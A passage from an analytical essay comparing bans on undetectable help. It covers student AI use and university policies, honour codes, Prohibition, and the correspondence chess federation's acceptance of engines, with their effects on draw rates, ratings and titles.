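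The same survey contains some evidence that norms restrain people. Among students who rarely or never used AI, ethical concerns were the most common reason given, followed by college policies that discouraged or prohibited it. The respondents came from an online panel that people choose to join, so they may not be typical.

Fewer students admit to cheating with AI than to using it. Kapoor (2026), in *The largest study of AI use by undergrads is in*, describes a spring 2024 survey of American research universities in which about two-thirds of students used generative AI and at least 9% of those users said they had cheated with it. The researchers cautioned that a ban would not stop the cheating. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 study in which Reiter and colleagues surveyed university students with a method that makes embarrassing answers easier to give. Reiter's team estimated that 16% had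 used AI in an exam or assignment without saying so, while 69% had used it for any university work. Some of the 16% may have broken no rule, and some students who did break one may have persuaded themselves otherwise.

The one direct measurement of compliance with a ban comes from supervised work. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes report an experiment at Middlebury that allowed some students to use AI while learning and forbade it to others. About 1% of the second group used it anyway, and permission raised use by about 61 percentage points. But research assistants proctored the sessions, so the 1% shows only how well a supervised ban works. None of these studies observed students working at home under a ban.

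### Honour codes

Some American colleges have long used honour codes, under which students pledge not to cheat, often sit exams without invigilators and may run the disciplinary hearings themselves. For a study published in 1993, Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 American colleges. Students at colleges with honour codes admitted to less cheating than students elsewhere. However, how much students thought their peers cheated predicted their own admitted cheating better than whether their college had a code, which fits the traffic-light results.

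The comparison may make honor codes look more effective than they are. Students who dislike cheating may choose colleges with a code, and students who have signed a pledge may be more reluctant to admit breaking it, even in an anonymous survey. A code also involves more than a pledge, such as student courts and a tradition that older students pass on.

Researchers have had trouble showing that a pledge works by itself. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that students stopped overstating their test scores after signing a statement that the test fell under their university's honour system, even though the universities had no honour code. They also reported that people stopped cheating after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. A group of laboratories repeated the Ten Commandments experiment in 2018 and found no such effect. In 2021 PNAS retracted a related paper, on signing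 a form before filling it in, because of fabricated data.

Middlebury has had an honour code for decades, which may partly explain why so few of its students said they would defy a ban. Another university that copied the code's wording could not expect the same answer from its own students.

### What Prohibition did to drinking

The United States banned the manufacture, transport and sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. People "massively and openly violated" the law, according to *From Prohibition to Regulation*, which describes speakeasies, smugglers and sometimes poisonous liquor. Drinking still fell. Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated that consumption dropped at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60% or 70% within several years. It stayed about the same just after repeal and returned to its pre-Prohibition level only later.

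Nobody recorded how much people drank illegally, so these are inferences from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime that tend to rise and fall with drinking. Each statistic is flawed. Cirrhosis, a liver disease, takes years of heavy drinking to develop, so deaths from it lag behind increases in consumption. Bad liquor can kill people who drink no more than before, and arrests for drunkenness depend on how the police behave. Wartime restrictions and state bans had also begun to affect drinking before 1920, so it is hard to say what the national ban added.

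In later work, the same economist gave the law less credit. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He suggested several reasons, including that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive as a "forbidden fruit" and that smugglers may have evaded the law so cheaply that prices barely rose. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by about 10% to 20%, while state bans had little effect.

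Prohibition is only loosely comparable to a university's ban on AI, because it did not make drinking itself illegal. So far as it worked, it did so by making alcohol harder to buy. A university's ban leaves ChatGPT as cheap and easy to reach as before, so only conscience and the fear of getting caught deter students from using it. The change in drinking over time may be a better guide. If Miron and Zwiebel are right, drinking recovered much of its initial fall within a few years, so a university that surveys its students in the first term of a ban could easily overestimate the ban's lasting effect.

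### The cost to those who obey, and to everyone else

Some Middlebury students called blanket bans unfair, because students who follow them fall behind those who use AI secretly. An unenforced ban also leads people to suspect each other, often more than they should. In a survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates described by The Hechinger Report, 60% said they used AI tools, while 90% believed that the average student did. Some of the gap may come from students hiding their own use. Contractor and Reyes report that 17% of Dartmouth College students said they frequently drafted essays with AI, but students believed that 63% of their peers did. About 40% felt they had to use AI on take-home work because so many others were using it.

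These beliefs matter because a large share of people obey only if others do. A student who thinks 63% of classmates are cheating is more likely to cheat too, whatever the true figure is. Publishing honest estimates of AI use might therefore increase compliance more than another warning about penalties. That works only if students overestimate AI use, and the estimates would be credible only if the university could measure that use.

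Enforcement also becomes selective, because it mostly catches careless students, along with some innocent ones. When most students break a rule and few are penalised, a lecturer has great freedom to choose whom to pursue, and if students suspect favouritism, it will be hard to disprove.

A total ban also forbids help that few people object to. Among Middlebury students who used AI, 85.1% used it to explain concepts, the most common use, while 25.2% used it to write essays. Among students with below-median grades in their first year, 68.5% used AI at least a few times a month, compared with 54.1% of the others. Most Middlebury students believe that AI helps them learn, though their belief isn't evidence that it does. If a chatbot's explanations do help, weaker students who obey a ban lose the most.

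Finally, students and teachers stop talking openly about AI. In Kapoor's interview, a researcher on the study of research universities said students find it very hard to navigate their classes' different policies. At Middlebury, 19% found the rules in their courses unclear. Asking would help, but a student who asks whether a chatbot may check an argument comes close to admitting to having used one that way. Under a total ban, students are therefore likely to settle such questions among themselves.

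## Why did international correspondence chess allow engines?

Correspondence chess players had to decide what to do about undetectable help long before universities did. They send each other moves by post, by email or, in most events today, through a web server. Under the standard time limit of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), each player has 50 days for every ten moves, so a game of 40 moves can last 400 days. When moves went by postcard, a player might make one every three or four weeks and spend a year or more winning a single endgame, according to The Independent's *Chess*. Players study their positions at home, unsupervised.

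In ordinary chess, the laws of FIDE, the world chess federation, forbid players to consult notes or books during a game, or to analyse on a second board. But correspondence players have long looked up openings, searched databases of old games and moved the pieces around on a spare set. So when chess programs came on sale, many of them saw the programs as another kind of reference book.

### From weak tool to written rule

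Winter's *Chess and Computers* reprints a 1989 letter from a German reader, Ludwig Steinkohl, who reported that correspondence players accepted computers just as they accepted books on theory. He wrote that people had stopped predicting that computers would kill the game. He wondered whether computers helped at all, since some players thought letting one analyse all night achieved nothing.

Such doubts were reasonable for some years. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls winning a North American invitational event as late as 1996 with nine more wins than losses, when the engines on sale were too weak to matter. Edwards later won the 32nd world correspondence championship. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but those games lasted hours. Harding (2003), in *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?*, judged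 that computers already dominated five-minute games, that a grandmaster had a fair chance at the slower pace of championship chess, and that a skilled human was still definitely stronger at correspondence speed. With days for each move, a person could in theory analyse more deeply than a program, and might use a program to check the analysis.

The federation's rules from these years did not make clear whether players could use engines. For email play, ICCF (1999) adopted FIDE's laws "where applicable", and its articles on sending, timing and recording moves do not mention engines. Since correspondence players had never followed FIDE's ban on books, the phrase left it unclear whether they could use a program. The code of conduct in ICCF (2004) didn't mention engines either. It expected players to decide their own moves and called it unacceptable to let someone else play for them, because ratings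 and titles depend on the named person having played the games. A strict reader could have taken this to forbid copying an engine's moves.

In 2006 the ICCF president, Mohamed Samraoui, rejected any such reading in an address to FIDE. He argued that players could always ethically use modern tools to analyse their games, just as they could move the pieces around. He said most strong correspondence players believed programs would never kill the game, and noted that a correspondence grandmaster had beaten Hydra, a powerful chess machine.

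The current rules require players to decide their own moves, but explicitly let them first consult any publicly available source, including engines, databases and endgame tablebases, which give the correct result of every position with seven or fewer pieces. In 2025 the federation's congress added a phrase confirming that rated events must allow computers.

The federation therefore seems never to have banned engines. Its rules did not cover them, so players developed their own habits, which officials later wrote down.

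### How much did enforcement matter?

Players often say that engines were allowed because a ban would be hard to enforce. Wharam, in *Using computers in correspondence chess*, calls bans on engines "unenforceable" and describes accepting engines as the only practical solution, and the one the ICCF chose. He is an international master who dislikes relying on engines, so he had no personal reason to defend the rule, but he was explaining a decision that others had made. Samraoui, speaking for the ICCF, said instead that engines were a legitimate tool and did the game no harm.

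The difficulty of enforcing an engine ban cannot be the whole explanation, because the federation still has a rule that is just as hard to enforce. In individual events, players may not take advice from another person about a game in progress. A player who telephones a grandmaster leaves no more trace than one who runs an engine. The federation can detect only some breaches, such as "mirror games", in which a player copies one opponent's moves against another with the colours reversed. A director can detect these by comparing the two games on the server.

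Allowing engines makes the ban on human advice easier to maintain. When every player has a program that is stronger than any grandmaster, a grandmaster's advice adds little. As in the contest with 100 entrants, a rule needs very little enforcement when breaking it barely helps a cheat. The remaining temptation is to let a better analyst play the whole game. The 2025 congress also forbade anyone to hold several accounts under different names, whether a person or a program runs them. The penalty is suspension from all of them.

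Whatever its reasons for allowing engines, the federation would have struggled to enforce a ban. Under the 1999 email rules, the players kept the record of a game and sent it to the tournament director on request, so the director might not see the moves until a dispute arose. The federation's appeals tribunal had handled nine cases by then, and accusations of engine use could have brought many more.

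At the 2004 congress, the president, Josef Mrkvička, reminded delegates that all the officials were volunteers with limited hours (ICCF, 2004). The number of players was falling in almost every country, and dozens of email and web clubs were offering free games. The congress set aside 15,000 Swiss francs for the next year's work on its new server. These problems gave the federation good reason to avoid accusing its own members of using engines, although the minutes do not make that connection.

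Timing made it easier to allow engines, because players were already used to them by the time an engine could decide a game. A ban in 1989 would have worked at first but weakened as engines improved. Universities had no similar period to adjust, because ChatGPT could already write a passable essay when students first got access to it.

### The bodies that ban engines

Some other organisations ban engines, and players do not always know which rule applies. In a Lichess forum thread, *correspondence games*, one player had assumed that correspondence chess was "no holds barred", then learned that the ICCF allowed engines but the CCLA, the American league, did not. Another accepted Lichess's ban but wanted the site to display it more prominently.

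| Organisation | Engines | Who looks for breaches |
|---|---|---|
| ICCF | Allowed | Nobody needs to |
| CCLA, Traditional events | Banned | The opponent, who must supply proof |
| CCLA, Advanced events | Allowed | Nobody needs to |
| US Chess, the national federation | Banned | Opponents and tournament directors |
| Chess.com, "daily" games | Banned | Paid staff and software |
| Lichess, correspondence games | Banned | Volunteer moderators and software |

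All of these bodies let players consult opening books, but they differ on engines and, in some cases, tablebases. Chess.com forbids tablebases in daily games, while the ICCF lets players use them to claim a result.

Figures on how often the two American bodies penalise anyone are hard to find, but Chess.com publishes more. In 2020 it reported closing more than 500 accounts a day for cheating, and in 2022 it estimated that fewer than 0.14% of its players ever cheat. Both figures cover games at every speed, most of them far faster than daily games, so they do not measure how common engine use is in correspondence play. The 0.14% estimate also depends on how many cheats the company can detect.

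### Why a large website can police better

The simplest test for engine use is to count how often a player chooses the engine's top move. Suppose an honest player does so 55% of the time, and a cheat who consults the engine only now and then does so 58% of the time. In a tournament of 15 players, the cheat plays 14 games, with perhaps 420 moves after the opening. Over that many moves, about one honest player in nine would reach at least 58% by luck. Over 10,000 moves on a website, almost none would.

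A website also has more information about each player. In its 2022 report accusing the American grandmaster Hans Niemann of cheating online, Chess.com said it compared players with their own past results and with players of similar strength, checked whether they spent longer on difficult moves than on easy ones, and monitored their browser behavior, such as repeated switching to another window. Lichess trains software on the games of players its moderators have caught, and the software refers new suspects to the moderators. Like the ICCF, Lichess depends on volunteers, and it is a charity funded by donations, so its advantage over the ICCF must come largely from the number of games it holds.

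A website can also act on weaker evidence because its penalties do less harm. A player who wrongly loses a free account loses a username and a playing record, but one who wrongly loses an ICCF grandmaster title, which FIDE recognises, loses the reward for years of work in front of people who know their name. Under the rule for justified penalties in the first section, the federation would need to be much surer that a player had cheated.

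These advantages shrink when the games are slow. A two-day gap between moves may mean that a player was thinking hard or was at work. Daily players can also run an engine on a second device, which the website cannot see. More fundamentally, matching an engine's moves is weaker evidence of cheating in slow games, because honest players who spend three evenings on a position will find the engine's move more often than they would in a five-minute game. Nobody knows exactly how much more often, so an honest player who analyzes carefully may have a record very similar to that of a careful cheat. Chess.com and Lichess can probably catch daily players who copy every move, but they are much less likely to catch one who uses an engine only for a few difficult positions.

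### The players' case for engines

Under the ICCF's rule, players don't have to wonder whether an opponent is cheating. Wharam starts each game expecting the opponent to use an engine and steers towards positions that engines handle badly. He finds this adds a dimension to the game. He plays between 10 and 20 games at a time and does about 90% of his thinking while cycling or walking. His rating rose slowly over the years even as engines improved. His record shows that a reluctant engine user could still compete under the permissive rule, though one player's results cannot establish that his method would work for others.

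Players under the same rules may still have unequal equipment, and one member of the Lichess thread asked whether games would be decided by who had the best engine and the fastest computer. Edwards says that most players can now afford powerful desktop computers, and that large databases of games are easy to buy or assemble. Some differences in hardware remain, but all players know that these are part of the contest, whereas an honest player may not know when an opponent is breaking a ban on engines.

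Players also argue that a person can add something to the engine's calculations. One wrote in another Lichess thread, *use of engines in correspondence games*, that anyone who simply follows an engine in the ICCF gets beaten. Edwards gives an example from one of his own games. At move 21, a specialist book on the opening considered only castling, and the engines of the time rated it best too, because it left White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that Black could then blockade the position and draw, so he moved a rook instead, aiming for a different endgame, and won at move 77. The engines could not calculate far enough ahead to find that the extra pawn was useless in the first endgame and that the second was winning.

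Such work can also improve opening theory. In 2017 Edwards played a new twelfth move against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. The move appears to lose a piece on a shallow search. Edwards found the idea himself and used a computer to confirm it. A month after the game ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move. Over-the-board players can study discoveries like this one, which Edwards could not have checked by computer if the rules had forbidden it.

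### The critics' case

Critics mainly complain that the contest has changed into something they don't enjoy. In a comment on the Chess Daily News post *Tim Harris just posted the following*, a former player of about 2100 strength, well above an ordinary club player, described giving up correspondence chess when the task changed from finding moves to sorting through computer replies. In the Chess.com discussion *Has "correspondence chess" lost its meaning?*, one member believed that many players had quit when engines arrived. The member also argued that weaker players don't understand positions well enough to guide an engine and only get in its way. If so, allowing engines benefits experts most, because only they can add anything to what the machine finds.

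These remarks come from people who chose to post on forums, so they cannot show how many players left because of engines. Players were also leaving for free websites at the time, and some would have given up postal chess anyway. Players disagree about whether engines help people learn. One member of the Lichess discussions feared that nobody would improve if everyone used them, while another thought seeing the engine's best ideas was an excellent way to improve.

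The argument about human planning depends on how strong the engines are, and the critics' case on this point has grown stronger. Harding in 2003 and Samraoui in 2006 could point to people who outplayed machines at slow speeds. Edwards's winning examples predate neural-network engines such as Leela and recent versions of Stockfish. In his world championship final, he spent 37 moves inducing an opponent to advance one pawn one step further, as part of a long plan that he then had to abandon. He now thinks slow manoeuvring of that kind, in positions where the pawns are locked, may be the main remaining hope for humans, and he writes that it has suddenly become hard to win.

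Players who dislike the ICCF's permissive rule can join the CCLA's Traditional events or play daily games on Chess.com instead, if they accept the risk that an opponent is cheating. A student who objects to a university's AI rule usually cannot take the same degree under a different rule, so a university that copied the ICCF would impose its choice on many more people who did not want it.

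## What did legal engines do to correspondence chess?

Players in the ICCF's leading events now draw nearly all their games. In *Correspondence Chess*, a 2015 open letter to the federation, the correspondence grandmaster Nickel counted 1,512 games from events that began between 2010 and 2013 and found that 82.3% were draws. The games came from three world championship finals and 13 sections of the candidates' tournament, the stage before the final. The statistician Mark Glickman puts the draw rate between top players at about 95% in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025). In November 2025 Nickel put the rate at around 98% in many tournaments.

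These figures cover different sets of games, so they show the direction of change better than its size. The world championship finals are easier to compare with one another.

| Final | Began | Finished games | Draws | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26th | 2010 | 135 | 110 | 81.5% |
| 27th | 2011 | 136 | 120 | 88.2% |
| 28th | 2013 | 121 (by June 2015) | 109 | 90.1% |
| 33rd | 2022 | 136 | 126 | 92.6% |
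| 34th | 2024 | About 57 (by August 2026) | All | 100% |

### A title decided by a death

The 33rd final ran from November 2022 to August 2025, and its 17 players each met all the others once. It ended with 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins resulted from the death in December 2023 of Aleksandr Dronov of Russia, a three-time champion, according to the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* to the federation's congress (Tani, 2025). Ten players shared the title.

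The ten joint champions each had 15 draws and the win over Dronov, which made 8½ points out of 16. The other six drew all their games, including the one with Dronov, and scored 8. They had presumably finished that game before he died, so a player who agreed an early draw with him missed a share of the world championship. If officials had judged the ten unfinished games to be draws, all 17 players would have finished level. The 2025 congress considered a proposal to bring back such judgments. Lockwood (2025), in *ICCF Services Director's Report to Congress*, estimated that building them into the website would cost €1,200.

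The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players and therefore 105 games. By August 2026, 54% of the games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws" (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). If the draw rate were still 82.3%, the chance that all 57 finished games would be draws is about 1 in 66,000. At a draw rate of 95% the chance is about 1 in 19, and at 98% it is nearly 1 in 3. But quick draws finish first, so the remaining games may still produce a winner.

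### Why draws reveal so little

Most experts believe that a game of chess ends in a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake. A player who spends several days checking each move with a strong engine almost never makes one. Engines correct weaker players as well as stronger ones, so the results no longer show who is stronger. The same happened in the contest with 100 entrants once a model could score 90 without help.

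Suppose that two players draw a share *d* of their games, and that the better one wins a share *w* of the others. The number of games they must play before the better player's lead is about twice the typical effect of luck is roughly

*n* = 1 / [(1 − *d*)(*w* − ½)²].

If the better player wins three of every four decisive games, it takes about 90 games to tell which player is better at a draw rate of 82.3%, 320 at 95% and 800 at 98%. A player in a 17-player final plays 16 games, which can take almost three years.

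Wins are now so rare that accidents have more effect on the results. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with two more wins than losses, and he reports in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Nickel had already observed in 2015 that one or two wins against weaker or indisposed opponents would often have been enough to win a big tournament.

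### Rating players who almost always draw

The ICCF used to rate its players with the Elo system, which predicts a player's average score from the difference between two ratings. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 200 points above the opponent should average about 0.76 per game. After each game the player's rating changes by

*K*(*S* − *E*),

where *S* is the score, *E* is the predicted score and *K* is a constant that sets the size of the adjustment.

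Elo ratings work badly when nearly every game is drawn. At a draw rate of 95%, a player who wins every decisive game still averages only 0.525, which corresponds to a lead of 17 rating points under the Elo formula. At 98%, the lead is 7 points. Larger gaps between players shrink over time because the higher-rated player loses points with every draw. When two players with equal ratings draw, neither rating changes. Glickman reports that the federation's ratings stagnated and did less to distinguish its best players.

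Glickman also studied over-the-board games between masters in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025). For a given rating difference, draws became more likely as the players' average rating rose. The Elo prediction depends only on the rating difference, so it does not account for this pattern. His model lets the chance of a draw depend on both players' strength.

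A simplified version, which ignores the advantage of moving first, gives each possible result a weight. If the players' strengths are *a* and *b*, the weights are e^*a* for a win by the first player, e^*b* for a win by the second, and e^(*c* + (1 + *k*)(*a* + *b*)/2) for a draw. The chance of each result is its weight divided by the sum of all three. For two players of equal strength *s*, the chance of a draw is therefore

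e^(*c* + *ks*) / (2 + e^(*c* + *ks*)).

The draw rate between two equal players is the same at every strength if *k* is zero, and rises with their strength if *k* is positive. With *c* = 0.7 and *k* = 1, for example, two players of strength 0 draw half their games, while two players of strength 3 draw 95%.

In a model like this, a draw between two strong players is evidence that both are strong, so it should slightly raise both ratings. The loser of a decisive game should lose more points than the winner gains. A stronger player who draws with a weaker one loses much less than under Elo, because the model already predicts a draw. The ICCF approved Glickman's system in 2022 and began to use it in 2023, with moderated parameters. Draws now pull unequal players' ratings together more slowly, but the system cannot recover differences in skill that no longer show up in the results.

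### Entries and titles

Many people still want to play. The preliminaries of the world championship attracted 180 players in 2025 and 221 in 2026. Entries to the semi-finals fell from 135 to 130. Tani describes entries for the championship as stable overall.

Other events are shrinking. Norm tournaments, in which players earn results that count towards a title, had 1,086 entries in 2024 and 1,000 in 2025. They had 406 in the first half of 2026, about a fifth fewer than the 504 in the same months of 2025. The federation also has trouble filling its most prestigious event. It wanted 17 players for the 34th final but found only 15 who had qualified and agreed to play. It had planned the 35th final for late 2026 and now hopes to start it in the second or third quarter of 2027. It is unclear why qualified players decline, but the prospect of several years of near-certain draws probably discourages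 some.

The federation is also short of money. Lockwood estimates the worldwide market for its kind of chess at no more than a few thousand players, and warns that official titles and recognition by FIDE are no longer enough to attract them. The 2025 congress considered proposals to abolish prize money and to raise entry fees by half. Legal engines may not be the cause, since the federation was already losing players to free websites in 2004.

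The federation awarded 841 titles between April 2025 and May 2026, up from 462 in the previous period, according to the *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner to the ICCF Congress 2026, Neuhardenberg* (Frerichs, 2026). The later period was 14 months long and the earlier one 12, so the monthly rate rose by about 56%.

| Title | Previous 12 months | April 2025 to May 2026 (14 months) | Scaled to 12 months |
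|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 14 | 27 | 23 |
| Senior international master | 21 | 119 | 102 |
| International master | 94 | 260 | 223 |
| Master | 145 | 232 | 199 |
| Expert | 180 | 195 | 167 |
| International arbiter | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 462 | 841 | 721 |

Almost all of the increase is in the higher titles. The number of new senior international masters rose nearly fivefold, while the number of new experts, the lowest playing title, fell slightly after the adjustment. It's unlikely that so many players suddenly became that much better. If a title requires about half the points against strong opponents, a player can earn it by drawing every game, which is fairly easy with a good engine.

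The new rating system may also have contributed. In a model like Glickman's, ratings rise on average if players draw more often than the model predicts, as they would if engines kept improving after the federation set the parameters. Higher ratings would let more people into the strongest norm tournaments. In 2024, the year after the federation changed its system, entries to the five highest classes of norm tournament rose by 74.5%, while entries to the five lowest fell by 29.6%. Tani wrote that he could not explain this. The link to ratings is a guess, and the 2024 congress also dealt with a proposal on how the federation awards titles. The title count is a poor measure of how correspondence chess is doing, because the standard for earning a title may have changed.

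### Giving draws different values

Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist, has proposed a finer scale for results. A win scores 5–0. A draw scores 3–1 in favour of the player with more material, or 2–2 if material is level or the game ends before move 31. For example, if one side has a rook and the other a knight, and neither can make progress, the player with the rook gets 3 points.

Nickel had suggested a milder version in 2015, based on ideas from the world champion Emanuel Lasker about a century earlier. A player who stalemated the opponent, or finished with an extra bishop or knight against a bare king, would get ¾ of a point instead of ½. Nickel expected about one draw in ten to become a partial win. At a draw rate of 98%, that would increase the share of games in which one player outscores the other from 2% to almost 12%. But he made the estimate when engines were weaker, and players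 may now find it easier to avoid these endings too.

The 78-game experimental tournament, which began on 15 November 2025, uses Rutar's scale to break ties. Its field of ten grandmasters and three senior international masters is stronger on paper than those of the last three world championship finals. Nickel expected to wait months for the first results. Under the federation's standard time limit, a 40-move game could last until late December 2026, so it is too early to judge whether the scale works.

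One reader of Nickel's announcement predicted that players would stop sacrificing material and that draws would rise to almost 100%. Under ordinary scoring, a player loses nothing by sacrificing a pawn if the worst result is a draw. On Rutar's scale, a win is worth 5 points, and a player who gives up a pawn and only draws gets 1 point instead of 2. The sacrifice is worthwhile only if it wins more than one time in four, and very few attacks against a player with an engine are that promising. Rutar replied to other commenters that his scale increases the advantage of moving first, so a level draw is a success for Black and White has a reason to avoid lifeless openings.

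The prediction tiebreak, which rewards players for foreseeing their opponents' replies, is also in use. According to BdF's *Nachrichten vom Weltfernschachverband* (2025), a news page of the German correspondence federation, the organisers of the Janko Bohak Memorial adopted it in October 2025. It ranks tied players but does not reduce the number of draws.

### Changing the starting position

Another approach is to start from positions in which one side is already better. The organisers of TCEC, a championship for chess engines, choose such openings because the engines would otherwise draw too often. In August 2025 the ICCF announced a trial of this format with TCEC's help. Bokar (2025), in *Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration*, credits the idea to Gareth Yeo of Wales and Tansel Turgut of Turkey, one of the ten players who shared the 33rd world title. The trial does not count towards ratings,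 but the federation hopes the format could eventually earn players title norms.

The trial has two sections of seven players, most of them rated above 2,500, who play each opponent in their section twice. Play began on 1 September 2025. ICCF's *WLS/UOTT1 S B, Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B* listed all 42 games of that section as still running in November 2025. Harvey Williamson, one of the players, wrote in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025) that he was glad to be in an event where 99% of games would not be draws.

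Fewer draws would not necessarily make the results more informative. Suppose two players take turns with the better side of the same opening. If the better side always wins, the match ends 1–1, which reveals no more than two draws would. The match has a winner only if one player converts the advantage and the other does not. If the better side wins with probability *v* and otherwise draws, the chance of this is 2*v*(1 − *v*), which peaks at 50% when *v* = 0.5 and is only about 2% when *v* = 0.99. The trial therefore needs openings close to the border between a win and a draw, and that border may move as engines improve at attack and defence.

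In Chess960, the organisers shuffle the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 arrangements, so players can use opening books and databases much less, though they can still consult engines. The federation's latest result is from its 70th Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup, which ended in June 2026 after five years. Seventy-four players entered the preliminaries and seven contested the final (ICCF, 2026). Iurii Koshmak won with 7½ points out of 12, ahead of Paul Muljadi on 7 and two players on 6½.

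Koshmak's 62.5% was a clearer victory than the 53% that won ten players the 33rd world championship. But several players in the preliminaries and the final ran out of time and forfeited games. In his report, Mariusz Wojnar says this "significantly disturbed" the results and left many players dissatisfied. The scores therefore don't show how much Chess960 itself reduces draws. Koshmak also earned a place in a world championship final in ordinary chess.

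### What a person can still add

Edwards used to win mostly by researching better than his opponents. His opponents can now do similar research with little effort. One tool records the analysis of everyone who uses it, and a Chinese database evaluates every opening move. When Edwards later checked his old games with the new engines, he found serious errors in almost every game.

Knowing an opponent's habits is still useful. In the 32nd final, Edwards chose his opening partly because his opponent, Sergey Osipov, had handled it inaccurately before. He planned to lure one of Black's pawns three squares down the board, then regroup and attack on the other side, but he had to abandon this long plan.

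After the pawn's first step, Edwards believed he could force the second, but doing so would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules of chess allow a draw after 50. The game ended in a draw at move 119. So the rules of chess, as well as the strength of engines, limit planning far beyond what an engine calculates. If two people's different contributions both end in a draw, a rating or a tournament table cannot show whose was better.

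### Was it permission or stronger engines?

Correspondence players were openly using computers by 1989, and the ICCF's president was defending the practice in 2006. Yet almost a third of the games in one candidates' section that began in 2012 had a winner. The draw rate at the top level then rose from about 82% to about 98%. Engines were legal throughout, so permission alone cannot explain the increase. Engines, computers and databases all improved greatly in those years.

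Games played at the board provide a comparison, because players can prepare with engines but not consult them during play. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, studied 3.9 million such games from 2015 to 2023. In September 2020 the free engine Stockfish began to use a neural network and became much stronger. The draw rate was about 24% before the pandemic and about 28% after it. It rose by a similar amount when the same two players met again with the same colours, so a change in who was playing does not explain the rise.

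Ben-Moshe and Genesove did not observe how players prepared, and the pandemic may have changed their habits in other ways. Still, a gain of about four percentage points is small beside what happened in correspondence chess. A board player has to remember the engine's recommendations and think alone once the opponent departs from them. An ICCF player can consult the engine on every move, so each improvement in engines directly improves the moves played. The draw rate came close to 100% only with both strong engines and permission to use them during play. The two groups also differ in strength and thinking time, so the comparison cannot establish exactly how much each cause contributed.

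The study also illustrates why ratings can hide a general improvement. Players rated 2000 after the pandemic drew about as often as players rated 2144 had before it, and those rated 1700 drew about as often as pre-pandemic players rated 1906. Weaker players had apparently gained more. But the distribution of ratings barely changed, because a rating measures a player only against other players. Ben-Moshe and Genesove compare this to grading on a curve, where marks stay the same if everyone improves.

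Judging the ICCF's decision also requires considering what would have happened under a ban that nobody could enforce. Suppose that 60 of 100 players secretly used engines and that everyone played everyone else once. About 36% of the games would be between two users, 16% between two honest players and 48% between a user and an honest player. If the draw rates were 98%, 50% and 10% respectively, the overall rate would be about 48%. This tournament would have far more decisive games than one with legal engines, but most of them would be wins for players who broke the rule. Legalising engines would roughly double the draw rate by removing those wins, and the information lost from the results would mainly be about who had cheated.

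The case for banning engines was stronger when they were weaker, or among players who would nearly all have obeyed a ban. Decisive games then reflected a good deal of human skill, and a ban could have preserved some of it. The CCLA runs Traditional events, which ban engines, alongside Advanced events, which allow them, so comparing the two could be a useful test of whether players obey a ban. If the draw rate in Traditional events has risen almost as high as in Advanced ones, many Traditional players are probably using engines anyway.

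## What do universities gain and lose by allowing AI in unsupervised work?

Correspondence chess has no supervised games, so the International Correspondence Chess Federation had to choose one rule for all play. A university, by contrast, can allow AI at home and also test students in a room without it. The University of Sydney has rebuilt its assessment around this combination, and other Australian universities are adopting versions of it.

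### Sydney's two lanes

In 2024, University of Sydney students needed their course lecturer's permission to use generative AI in an assessment. The university estimated that only about 15% of its roughly 30,000 assessments were secure, which mostly meant supervised. Lecturers banned AI in about three-quarters of the others, so nearly two-thirds of all assessments had a ban that nobody could enforce.

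In November 2024 the University of Sydney (2024) announced that it would reverse the rule in two steps. From the first semester of 2025, students could use AI in everything except exams and supervised tests, unless the lecturer forbade it. Lecturers who forbade it in take-home work were expected to assess the risks and explain the decision in the course outline. From the second semester, every assessment was in one of two "lanes", secure or open. Lecturers could still restrict AI in secure assessments, which students do in person, but not in open ones, where students only have to acknowledge using it.

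Sydney therefore limits AI only where it can enforce the limit. The university rejects "traffic light" schemes, in which a lecturer might allow AI for editing an essay but not for drafting it, because nobody can check how a student used AI at home. Instead, lecturers offer a "menu": they advise students which uses of AI will help them learn and leave the choice to them.

Some students will have AI do everything and will learn nothing. Liu and Bridgeman, two Sydney professors who defend the policy in *Why banning the banning of AI in assessment*, accept this and expect the secure assessments to expose such students. The university then only needs to find out whether a student can do the work, and an exam shows this much more reliably than a detector shows AI use.

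But the exam has to count for enough of the final mark. Sydney lets a written exam make up between 30% and 60% of the mark for a course. A student who submits AI-written coursework that earns 100 and then scores 10 in the exam would get a final mark of 73 if the exam counts for 30%, and 46 if it counts for 60%. With a pass mark of 50, the exam must count for more than about 56% to fail this student. A "hurdle" rule, under which students must pass the exam whatever their other marks, would fail this student at any weight. In April 2025 the University of Sydney (2025) told staff that many secure assessments would naturally become hurdles.

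### Decisions for the degree and for the course

The people who run a degree decide which abilities students must demonstrate under supervision, and when. Each course's lecturer chooses the types of assessment, designs the open (unsupervised) tasks and decides whether students may use AI in supervised ones. A course can consist entirely of open assessments if other courses in the degree test the same abilities under supervision, according to the University of Sydney's *Teaching and Learning Response to Artificial Intelligence*.

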